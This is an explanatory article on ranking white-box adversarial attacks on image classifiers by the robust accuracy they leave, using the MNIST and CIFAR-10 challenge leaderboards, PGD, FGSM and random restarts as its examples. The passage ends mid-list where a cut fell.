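# Ranking white-box attacks to measure the worst-case robustness of neural networks

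## What does it mean to rank attacks by the accuracy they leave?

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A network that labels nearly every ordinary picture correctly will often mislabel the same picture after someone changes its pixels very slightly, sometimes too little for a person to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one an attack. They usually measure how well a network resists by running an attack on a set of test images and calculating the share that the network still labels correctly, which is called its robust accuracy.

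The accuracy left after an attack depends on the attack as much as on the network, because a weak attack leaves a high accuracy even on a fragile network. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT used this to rank attacks in the *MNIST Challenge* (2017). They trained one network to be robust, made it a public target, and listed the attacks that outsiders submitted by the accuracy each one left, lowest first.

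### The network, the loss and the permitted changes

MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the network receives a list $x$ of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. It computes ten scores from this list, called logits, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest logit. The logits also depend on the network's weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts.

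The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong the network is on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. It is small when the logit for $y$ is well above the others and large when it isn't. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the logits to probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of quantities lists how fast the loss rises as each one increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce the loss. A gradient-based attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to increase it.

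Without a limit on the changes, an attack would be trivial, since the attacker could paint a 3 over a 7. So the rules fix a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. Both of the Mądry group's challenges use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which every pixel may change, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. The images within that limit form the "$\ell_\infty$ ball" around the original, which is geometrically a cube. In the MNIST challenge $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, so a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 may end anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of ordinary digital images. The radius has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that at a radius of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid grey,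 so no network can do better than guess.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, give the simplest case, a model whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. The largest shift an attacker can cause is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose all 784 weights are +0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel by 0.3 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by about 2.35, whereas choosing each direction at random typically shifts it by about 0.08. Deep networks aren't linear, but the example shows why random noise is a poor test of the worst case.

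The attacker needs the gradient to pick the right direction, and needs the weights to compute it exactly. A white-box attack may use everything about the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, so they must work from the network's outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they also work on the original. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not the reverse.

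### Why a lower score is a better measurement

The quantity that everybody would like to know is the true worst-case accuracy: the share of test images for which the network labels every point in the ball correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy in this strict sense. For $n$ test images it is

$$A_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

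where $f$ is the network's answer, $\delta$ is the change to the image (with pixels kept between 0 and 1), and the bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single bad point anywhere in the ball brings the minimum to 0.

Nobody can compute this by trying every point. Even if pixels took only the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, a radius of 0.3 would leave each of the 784 pixels at least 77 options, or more than $10^{1400}$ images in each ball. Cleverer exact methods exist, but Croce and colleagues point out that they don't scale to large networks, and that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer ones, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

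An attack produces one point per image. If the network misclassifies that point, the image is unsafe, but a correct classification doesn't rule out errors elsewhere in the ball. Every safe image therefore counts as correct under any attack, and some unsafe images may too, so the accuracy an attack leaves is an upper bound on $A_{\text{true}}$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) contrasts this approach with proving a lower bound (later called certified accuracy), which is sounder but much harder to carry out. The paper adds that an upper bound from attacks that often fail may be of no use.

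We can rank attacks this way because, for the same network, images and radius, every attack leaves an accuracy at or above the true worst-case accuracy. The lower of two scores is therefore closer to the true value, even though we don't know that value. The result is also easy to check. An entrant in the MNIST challenge submits an array of 10,000 altered images, and the organisers confirm that no pixel has changed by more than the radius allows and run the network on them. The bound holds regardless of how the entrant made the images.

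An image that the network already misclassifies counts as an error before the attack begins, because leaving the image unchanged is allowed. Some papers use the term "adversarial example" only for images that the network classified correctly at first, and a success rate computed only over those images isn't directly comparable with a leaderboard accuracy.

### The standard attack, and training against it

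Most entries on the white-box board descend from projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ replaces each component of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit, and any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a pixel that began at 0.50 and is now at 0.795 would step up to 0.805, and the projection would return it to 0.80.

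Taking the sign of the gradient makes each step large enough to matter. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, report that on MNIST most components of the raw gradient lie between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, so adding them directly to pixel values would change almost nothing. But it also means that a pixel with a strong effect on the loss moves no further in a step than a pixel with hardly any.

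The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is older and cruder. It computes only $x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes this as one step of PGD with $\alpha = \varepsilon$ (taken from the original image, without the random start). FGSM works when the gradient at the original image predicts the loss well out to the edge of the ball. For an ordinary network, that prediction can be good enough. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018), FGSM reduced an MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% on unaltered images to 6.4%.

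The same paper gives the recipe for the network in the challenge. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary goal of low average loss with

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker seeks the inner maximum, and the trainer tries to minimize it. In practice, the trainer repeatedly takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies following the gradient at the inner maximum. Its conditions don't strictly hold here, because the network isn't smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to the attack used in its training, so testing it with the same attack is likely to overestimate its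 robustness, which is a good reason to invite outsiders to attack it.

Better attacks lowered the measured accuracy of the paper's adversarially trained MNIST network, which scored 98.8% on unaltered images. FGSM left 95.6%, PGD with 40 steps left 93.2%, and PGD with 100 steps left 91.8%, or 89.3% with 20 random restarts. Each figure is a correct upper bound on the same network's worst-case accuracy, and the last one shows that FGSM's bound was loose by at least six points. Bounds can be much looser than that. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares attacks under a different norm, $\ell_2$, which limits the overall Euclidean size of the change. It reports that the second-best attack on MNIST, a form of PGD, in its worst case left an accuracy 50.4% above the lowest found by any attack.

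### Three numbers that all get called "worst"

PGD starts at a random point, so two runs give different adversarial examples and usually different scores. An experimenter can report several runs in more than one way, and papers use the word "worst" for different quantities.

The *lowest single-run accuracy* is the smallest score that any one run leaves over the whole test set. The *empirical worst-case accuracy* counts an image as misclassified if any run fooled the classifier on it, which merges the successes of all the runs into one set of adversarial examples. *ME-Net* (2019), a paper about a defence that randomly masks parts of the image, states this rule for several restarts, where the classifier succeeds on an image only if none of them fooled it. The true worst case is taken over every point in the ball.

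Here is an invented example with ten images and three runs. The last column is one that no experimenter gets to see.

| Image | Run A | Run B | Run C | Merged | Whole ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (wrong before any change) | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| 2 | lost | lost | correct | lost | lost |
| 3 | lost | correct | correct | lost | lost |
| 4 | correct | lost | correct | lost | lost |
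| 5 | correct | lost | correct | lost | lost |
| 6 | correct | correct | lost | lost | lost |
| 7 | correct | correct | correct | correct | lost |
| 8 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 9 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 10 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| **Accuracy** | **70%** | **60%** | **80%** | **40%** | **30%** |

The lowest single-run accuracy is 60%, the empirical worst-case accuracy is 40% and the true worst-case accuracy is 30%. Run C ranks last of the three, but without it the empirical worst-case accuracy would be 50%, because only Run C found an adversarial example for image 6. The true worst-case accuracy is lower than the empirical one because image 7 has an adversarial example that all three runs missed.

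This order always holds, apart from ties. Every image that the best single run defeated is also lost in the merge, so the merged figure can't be higher than the lowest single-run figure. Every image lost in the merge has a real adversarial example in its ball, so the true figure can't be higher than the merged one. Adding runs can lower the merged figure but never raise it, so that figure is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

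Liu and Tsang's paper reports both measurable quantities, and they differ noticeably. For PGD with 200 steps on the challenge network, the "worst" of five separate runs is 92.56%, while the "empirical worst-case accuracy" after merging 50 restarts is 89.49%. Elsewhere, Liu and Tsang call a merged figure a "worst accuracy". A reader who compared one paper's single-run figure with another's merged figure could easily credit the second attack with an advantage that comes from how accuracy was counted.

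Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image across all the attacks tried. They acknowledge that, in practice, the strongest single attack often leaves almost the same accuracy. That may be true when one thorough attack is compared with several weaker ones, but it wasn't true of single PGD runs on this network.

DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, used an even worse measure, each defence's average accuracy over many attacks. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, Carlini (2019) objects that this average assumes an attacker who picks an attack at random, when a real attacker would use whichever one works. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC ranked a defence called NAT first by this average, although earlier attacks had already reduced NAT's accuracy below that of Mądry and colleagues' method. In the invented table,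 the average is 70%, more than twice the true value.

### Ranking attacks and ranking networks

The Mądry group's challenges fix a network and rank attacks, with the lowest accuracy at the top. *RobustBench*, a leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, instead ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the highest accuracy at the top. (AutoAttack's score combines the four attacks, since each runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to defeat.) Leaderboards that rank networks are more widely used today. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose, took its models from *RobustBench*, including 98 CIFAR-10 networks under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

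*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranks attacks across a range of networks, because an attack can be tailored to one network and do badly on another. It sets the same limit on computation for every attack, and compares each attack's result on an image with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on that image.

Leaderboards that rank attacks on a fixed network and leaderboards that rank networks under a fixed attack both report accuracy under attack, but the scores support different conclusions. On a fixed network, every score is an upper bound on the same true worst-case accuracy, so ranking the attacks by score also ranks them by how far they fall short of the worst case. A fixed attack, however, may come close to the true value for one network and miss it by a wide margin for another. Suppose network P scores 60% and network Q scores 50%, while their true worst-case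 accuracies are 30% and 48%. Both scores are valid upper bounds, but the leaderboard ranks P above Q even though Q is more robust.

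## How did the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges work, and what did they record?

The Mądry group opened its two challenges to test a defence and only later used them to rank white-box attacks. In 2017, other researchers were breaking most new defences soon after publication. Mądry and colleagues thought adversarial training had brought secure networks within reach, and to support that claim they invited outsiders to attack an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network. They also hoped later papers on defences would copy the format, since results are easier to compare when everyone attacks the same network.

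### A black-box contest with secret weights

The first MNIST entries date from 28 June 2017 and the first CIFAR-10 entries from 12 July. The organisers released the training code and the architecture of each network, but kept the weights and random seed secret so that nobody could rebuild the exact network. They also published a hash of each weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Entrants could later use it to check that the network the organisers released was the one they had been attacking.

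Because the weights were secret, entrants had to attack a substitute network. The organisers supplied two for each dataset, one adversarially trained and one trained on unaltered images ("naturally trained"). They filled in the first entries on both leaderboards with simple attacks on these substitutes.

The table below lists all the black-box entries. "CW" is a loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, that measures how far the highest wrong logit is above the correct one. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points is one image. The last column gives the number of images the secret network got wrong.

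| Dataset | Attack | Entrant | Date (2017) | Accuracy | Images lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | PGD, cross-entropy, on the adversarially trained substitute | organisers | 28 June | 97.79% | 221 |
| MNIST | FGSM, cross-entropy, on the adversarially trained substitute | organisers | 28 June | 97.66% | 234 |
| MNIST | Gaussian filter on selected pixels, adversarially trained substitute | anonymous | 27 August | 97.33% | 267 |
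| MNIST | PGD, cross-entropy, on the naturally trained substitute | organisers | 28 June | 96.81% | 319 |
| MNIST | FGSM, CW loss, on the naturally trained substitute | organisers | 28 June | 96.08% | 392 |
| MNIST | FGSM, CW loss, on a network of another architecture | Florian Tramèr | 29 June | 94.36% | 564 |
| MNIST | PGD on three adversarially trained copies | Florian Tramèr | 5 July | 93.54% | 646 |
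| MNIST | AdvGAN, which trains a second network to produce the changes | AdvGAN | 25 September | 92.76% | 724 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, CW loss, on the naturally trained substitute | organisers | 12 July | 85.23% | 1,477 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, CW loss, on the adversarially trained substitute | organisers | 12 July | 67.25% | 3,275 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, CW loss, on the adversarially trained substitute | organisers | 12 July | 64.38% | 3,562 |
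| CIFAR-10 | PGD, cross-entropy, on the adversarially trained substitute | organisers | 12 July | 63.39% | 3,661 |

Outsiders made progress only on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues counted about fifteen submissions for that dataset, and none for CIFAR-10 that beat their own attack. The naturally trained network was the better substitute for generating attacks on MNIST, but it was nearly useless on CIFAR-10. Its attacks left the target with 85.23% accuracy there, while a network the group had trained the same way as the target scored 87.3% on unaltered images.

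The organisers had planned to release the weights after about two months, but they extended both contests to 15 October. They published the MNIST weights on 19 October and the CIFAR-10 weights on 10 December. Publishing the weights ended the black-box contests, and the organisers set up white-box leaderboards for the same networks on 6 November (MNIST) and 10 December (CIFAR-10).

### What an entrant sent in

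Each submission was still a single array with altered versions of all 10,000 test images. For MNIST, no pixel value could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 images had 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and no value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Entrants emailed the file to the organisers, who checked it with a script and replied with the network's accuracy and its answer for every image.

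An attack qualified for the board if it beat every attack already listed. The organisers reserved the right to add new kinds of attack that fell short, but most of the attacks they listed after the opening day set a new record. The boards therefore usually omit attacks that did not beat the existing record when they were submitted.

The organisers encouraged entrants to describe their methods and offered to link to their code, but required neither. An entry called PCROS finished second on the MNIST board. Two days before the entry's date, the entrants announced on a GitHub page, wan-lab's *PCROS* (2020), that a paper and code would follow, but the page lists no releases. The score is still sound, but readers can't learn from the board how the attack works or how much computation it used.

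The rules also did not limit computation. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) attacked the MNIST network with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each, or up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image. FGSM needs one gradient computation per image, and the strongest attack the organisers themselves put on the white-box board, PGD with 50 restarts of 100 steps, needs at most 5,000.

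Because the weights were public, an entrant could also test every altered image before submitting and merge the successes from many runs, or from several different attacks, into the one array. The score was then an empirical worst-case accuracy. One entry that did this was named "Distributionally Adversarial Attack merging multiple hyperparameters".

### The MNIST white-box board

The organisers opened this board with six entries of their own, added twelve from outsiders over the next four years, and stopped accepting submissions on 3 May 2022. The table follows the copy of the board in Ecosyste.ms' *MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge*, but reverses the order to put the weakest attack first. The last column shows how many more images each attack caused the network to misclassify than the attack in the row above.

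| Attack | Entrant | Date | Accuracy | Images lost | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, CW loss | organisers | 6 Nov 2017 | 96.40% | 360 | |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | organisers | 6 Nov 2017 | 96.36% | 364 | 4 |
| 100-step PGD, CW loss | organisers | 6 Nov 2017 | 93.04% | 696 | 332 |
| 100-step PGD, cross-entropy | organisers | 6 Nov 2017 | 92.52% | 748 | 52 |
| 100-step PGD, CW loss, 50 restarts | organisers | 6 Nov 2017 | 89.71% | 1,029 | 281 |
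| 100-step PGD, cross-entropy, 50 restarts | organisers | 6 Nov 2017 | 89.62% | 1,038 | 9 |
| First-order attack on logit difference for the best target label | Samarth Gupta | 23 May 2018 | 88.85% | 1,115 | 77 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 13 Aug 2018 | 88.79% | 1,121 | 6 |
| Interval Attacks | Shiqi Wang | 6 Jan 2019 | 88.59% | 1,141 | 20 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, merged | Tianhang Zheng | 13 Jan 2019 | 88.56% | 1,144 | 3 |
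| Interval Attacks | Shiqi Wang | 28 Feb 2019 | 88.42% | 1,158 | 14 |
| MultiTargeted | Sven Gowal | 28 Aug 2019 | 88.36% | 1,164 | 6 |
| First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients | Zhuanghua Liu | 16 Oct 2019 | 88.32% | 1,168 | 4 |
| Square Attack | Francesco Croce | 14 Jan 2020 | 88.25% | 1,175 | 7 |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | Yusuke Tashiro | 15 Feb 2020 | 88.13% | 1,187 | 12 |
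| Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | "29 Feb 2019" | 88.06% | 1,194 | 7 |
| PCROS Attack | Chen Wan | 28 Oct 2020 | 88.04% | 1,196 | 2 |
| Guided Local Attack | Siyuan Yi | 30 Aug 2021 | 88.00% | 1,200 | 4 |

Most of the fall in accuracy happened on the first day. Going from FGSM to 100 steps of PGD fooled the network on 384 more images, and 50 restarts added another 290. Later outside entries added 162. The first, Samarth Gupta's, accounted for nearly half of those, and the next eleven added 85 in a little over three years.

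Some of the 364 images misclassified under FGSM would have been misclassified without the attack. The leaderboard doesn't list the secret network's accuracy on unaltered images, but the adversarially trained network in Mądry and colleagues' paper scored 98.8% on them, misclassifying about 120. That network is probably a separately trained copy, because FGSM involves no randomness, yet accuracy under it was 95.6% in the paper and 96.36% on the leaderboard. If the secret network was about as accurate on unaltered images, it would have misclassified about a third of the 364 anyway.

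Access to the weights made a large difference. A single run of 100-step PGD fooled the network on 24 more images than AdvGAN, the best attack in the black-box contest. The final leader of the white-box contest fooled it on 476 more than AdvGAN.

Liu and Tsang's attack took the lead from MultiTargeted by four images with 100 restarts. With 50 restarts, it left the network with 88.35% accuracy, which would have put it ahead by one image. The four-image lead is an exact measurement, since the network did get four more images wrong, but it is weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

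On 6 January 2019, Shiqi Wang's Interval Attacks passed the Distributionally Adversarial Attack by 20 images. A week later, Tianhang Zheng merged runs of the Distributionally Adversarial Attack with different settings and retook the lead by three images. Wang regained the lead in late February with a second Interval entry.

An attack's score also depends on how it is tuned. Gowal and colleagues tuned the step sizes and pixel-update rule of ordinary PGD. With the same 100 steps and 50 restarts as the organisers' entry, their version left 89.03% accuracy, fooling 59 more images than that entry. With 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps, it left 88.21%, which would have taken first place, according to the paper. But the board lists only their MultiTargeted attack, which aims at each wrong digit in turn and left 88.36%. The two attacks that led the board from October 2019 to February 2020, Liu's at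 88.32% and Croce's at 88.25%, were therefore both weaker than a version of PGD that never appeared on it.

The board also doesn't show which images each attack defeated, so a reader can't tell how much lower the accuracy would go if different entrants merged their arrays. Gowal and colleagues merged three of their own attacks and got an accuracy of 88.18%. The merged attack defeated only three more images than tuned PGD alone, so their attacks mostly succeeded on the same images.

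### An impossible date

The Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack, at 88.06%, is dated 29 February 2019, but 2019 wasn't a leap year. If the attack had arrived around the end of that month, it would have led until October 2020, and the next four entries by date, from MultiTargeted to Output Diversified Initialization, would never have been first.

In 2019, Gowal and colleagues reported first place with 88.36% and gave the Interval Attack's 88.42% as the previous best. Liu and Tsang wrote that their 88.32% beat every other method on the white-box board. *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) reported an 88.13% result that ranked first when it was submitted on 15 February 2020.

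The correct year is almost certainly 2020, which did have a 29 February. Every outside entry is then lower than the one before it, as we would expect from the rule for joining the board. With the corrected date, Tashiro's attack led for two weeks and Zheng's for the following eight months.

### The CIFAR-10 white-box board

The CIFAR-10 network was much weaker from the start. The first six rows below show the leaderboard in late August 2018, and the last three come from papers. Gowal and colleagues reported that the Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, overtook the 2018 leader, and that MultiTargeted then took first place. Tashiro and colleagues reported that their own attack, which picks starting points where the network's logits differ widely, also took first place.

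| Attack | Entrant | Date | Accuracy | Images lost | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | organisers | 10 Dec 2017 | 55.55% | 4,445 | |
| FGSM, CW loss | organisers | 10 Dec 2017 | 54.92% | 4,508 | 63 |
| 20-step PGD, CW loss | organisers | 10 Dec 2017 | 47.76% | 5,224 | 716 |
| 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | organisers | 10 Dec 2017 | 47.04% | 5,296 | 72 |
| 20-step PGD, cross-entropy, 10 restarts | Tianhang Zheng | 24 Aug 2018 | 45.21% | 5,479 | 183 |
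| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 21 Aug 2018 | 44.71% | 5,529 | 50 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack | Croce and Hein | 2019 | 44.51% | 5,549 | 20 |
| MultiTargeted | Gowal and colleagues | 2019 | 44.03% | 5,597 | 48 |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | Tashiro and colleagues | early 2020 | 43.99% | 5,601 | 4 |

These may not be the last entries. The CIFAR-10 challenge's repository last changed on 30 August 2021, according to OpenTrain's *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, a page that tracks the code behind research papers. The Guided Local Attack's entry on the MNIST board has the same date, so that attack may be on both boards.

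Zheng's PGD entry is an exception to the rule about records because it arrived three days after his stronger attack and never led, but it is a useful baseline. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) also used 10 restarts for its CIFAR-10 result, so extra restarts don't explain its lead of 50 images over PGD. On MNIST it used 50 restarts, the same number as the organisers' PGD entry, and led that entry by 83 images.

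Switching from FGSM to PGD mattered more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The attack of Tashiro and colleagues fooled the network on 1,093 more CIFAR-10 images than the best FGSM entry did, and the switch to PGD accounts for 788 of these, or 72%, compared with 46% on MNIST. Ten restarts added 17% and later attacks 11%. Access to the network's weights also mattered more on CIFAR-10. PGD with the cross-entropy loss fooled the secret network on 1,635 more images when it used that network's own gradients than when it used the adversarially trained substitute's, compared with 527 more on MNIST.

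## How much do random restarts lower the score?

On the challenge boards, PGD with 50 random restarts fooled the MNIST network on 290 more images than a single run did, and ten restarts added 183 images on CIFAR-10. Each restart runs the same attack from a new random starting point in the ball.

### Why the starting point matters

PGD increases the loss from its starting point until it reaches a local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but not necessarily the highest in the ball. In an example from Gowal and colleagues with one pixel and three classes, darkening the pixel enough changes the network's answer to class 2. Brightening it raises the logit for class 1, but never enough to overtake the correct class within the radius. The CW loss depends on the highest wrong logit, so it rises in both directions. A run that starts on the bright side moves to the bright edge and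 stays there without changing the answer, while a run that starts on the dark side succeeds. If the two sides are equally likely, one run succeeds half the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds with probability $1-(1-0.5)^2 = 75\%$.

In another test, on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two runs of PGD found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, the rate fell to 92.39%. A robust network has few reachable wrong classes, so PGD may miss adversarial examples most often on robust networks, which are the ones evaluators most want to test.

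For a fixed network, PGD runs differ only because of their random starting points. An image counts as a failure for the network once one run succeeds on it, so later runs can skip it. This saves little computation on the MNIST network, where nearly nine in ten images survive the attack.

### The expected score after N restarts

Let $p_i$ be the chance that one run from a random start defeats image $i$. The starting points are independent, so the image survives $N$ runs with probability $(1-p_i)^N$. (Papers usually count the first run as a restart, so "50 restarts" means 50 runs.) Averaging over the $n$ test images gives the expected accuracy:

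$$\mathbb{E}[A_N] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^N$$

Restarts can lower the score only through images with $0 < p_i < 1$, which some runs defeat and others don't. A safe image has $p_i = 0$ and counts as correct after any number of runs, while an image that every run defeats has $p_i = 1$ and already counts as wrong after the first run.

If each restart defeats an image with probability $p = 0.01$, 50 restarts defeat it with probability $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, and 100 restarts with probability about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 restarts. Fifty restarts succeed 99.5% of the time if $p$ is 0.1, but only 4.9% of the time if it is 0.001. As a rule of thumb, an attacker needs at least $1/p$ restarts to have a good chance.

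Returns diminish because the early runs remove the easy images. The expected fall in accuracy from one more run, after $N$ of them, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)^N$$

which can only shrink as $N$ grows. After 50 runs, hardly any images with $p$ above 0.1 remain, and the survivors are either safe or hard to defeat. Fifty failures don't distinguish between the two. They are fairly strong evidence that $p$ is below about 0.06, since an image with a higher $p$ would survive less than 5% of the time, but no number of failures brings that limit to zero.

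Even an unlimited number of restarts might not give the true worst-case accuracy. As $N$ grows, the expected score approaches the share of images with $p_i = 0$. Some of these images may still have adversarial examples that the attack can't reach from any starting point, or can reach only from a vanishingly small set of starting points.

### What the challenge results show

The clearest record comes from Liu and Tsang, who ran their variant of the Distributionally Adversarial Attack with quantised gradients on the secret MNIST network. A single run left 90.15% accuracy on average, while 50 restarts left 88.35% and 100 left 88.32%. Going from one run to 50 therefore made the network misclassify 180 more images, and the next 50 runs added three.

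The table shows that the attack may still have missed many adversarial examples. Each row gives the number of hard images there must have been, if they all had the same $p$, for the second 50 restarts to defeat three of them on average.

| Chance per run | Hard images at the start | Still undefeated after 100 restarts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | about 13 | about 5 |
| 0.001 | about 65 | about 58 |
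| 0.0001 | about 604 | about 598 |

The same three images are consistent with five missed adversarial examples or with several hundred. We know the number was at least 32 in this case because the final leader of the MNIST board defeated 32 more images than Liu and Tsang's attack did with 100 restarts.

Restarts lowered the score more for plain PGD than for their attack. With 200 steps, PGD's score averaged 92.79% over five single runs and fell to 89.49% after 50 restarts, a difference of 330 images. The lowest-scoring of the five runs was only 23 images below the average. A typical run defeated about two thirds as many images as 50 runs did together.

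Restarts also narrow the gap between attacks. Liu and Tsang's attack defeated 264 more images than PGD in single runs, but only 114 more after 50 restarts each. With more attempts, PGD could also defeat many of the images that Liu and Tsang's attack defeated in one run. A ranking after many restarts therefore depends less on how reliably each attack succeeds and more on which images it can defeat at all.

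On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues found that after enough restarts of plain PGD, adding more barely lowered the score. A tuned PGD with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps lowered it to 44.51%. Their MultiTargeted attack lowered it to 44.05% with the same number of steps, so at least 46 of the images that PGD failed to break were vulnerable.

### How much do the final losses vary?

In the paper that introduced the challenges, Mądry and colleagues studied restarts by measuring the loss that each run of PGD reached, rather than by counting defeated images. In 20 runs around the same image, the loss rose in a similar way each time and levelled off after a small number of steps. They then took five images from each dataset and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

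The runs found many separate maxima of nearly equal height. The final points were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and their directions from the original image were nearly perpendicular to each other. Along the line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but thought they would be hard to find with gradient methods.

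Restarts can defeat hundreds more images despite such similar losses because the network's answer changes at a threshold, where a small difference in loss can matter. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has a probability below 10%, so some other class must be ahead. A loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has a probability above 50%, so the answer is right. Between those values, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If an image's final losses cluster near the point where the answer changes, only some runs will defeat it. Ten images are also too few to conclude much about a test set of 10,000, of which the 290 extra images that restarts defeated on MNIST make up only 2.9%.

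### More steps or more restarts?

An attacker can use computation to run PGD for more steps, which helps when the loss is still rising at the last step, or to restart it more times, which helps when it has converged to a local maximum that isn't the highest.

On the MNIST network in Mądry and colleagues' paper, lengthening a single run from 40 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, for 2.5 times the computation. Repeating the 40-step run 20 times lowered it by 2.8 points, to 90.4%, for 20 times the computation. Running 100 steps 20 times lowered it by 3.9 points. The extra steps therefore lowered accuracy more for the computation they used, but restarts still helped after the run was lengthened. Adding steps beyond 100 made much less difference. On the secret network, with 50 restarts each, Zheng and colleagues' 200-step PGD fooled the network on just 13 more images than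 the organisers' 100-step version, for twice the computation.

Extra steps had an even larger advantage over restarts on CIFAR-10. Ten restarts of 20 steps left the secret network with 45.21% accuracy and took 200 gradient computations per image. Zheng and colleagues report 45.09% for a single run of 100 steps with no random start, which takes half as many. They don't specify whether they attacked the secret network or the public one trained in the same way, so the comparison is approximate. Running PGD for longer could therefore have produced some of the fall from 47.04% to 45.21% recorded for ten restarts on the leaderboard.

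Gowal and colleagues advise tuning the step size, the loss and the update rule with a single run, then adding as many restarts as compute allows. In their experiments, the last few successes took far more computation. On MNIST, their largest PGD run took 360 times as many gradient computations as their tuned version with 50 restarts and succeeded on 82 more images. On CIFAR-10, it took 900 times as many and succeeded on 67 more.

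### Choosing better starting points

Ordinary restarts pick a random point in the ball, but random changes to the pixels tend to cancel out, so the logits hardly change. This is especially true of adversarially trained networks, because they are trained to be insensitive to small changes. Starting points that are far apart as images may therefore produce almost identical logits.

Output-diversified initialisation spreads the starting points out by their logits instead. For each restart, Tashiro and colleagues do the following:

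1. Pick a random point $x$ in the ball, as usual.
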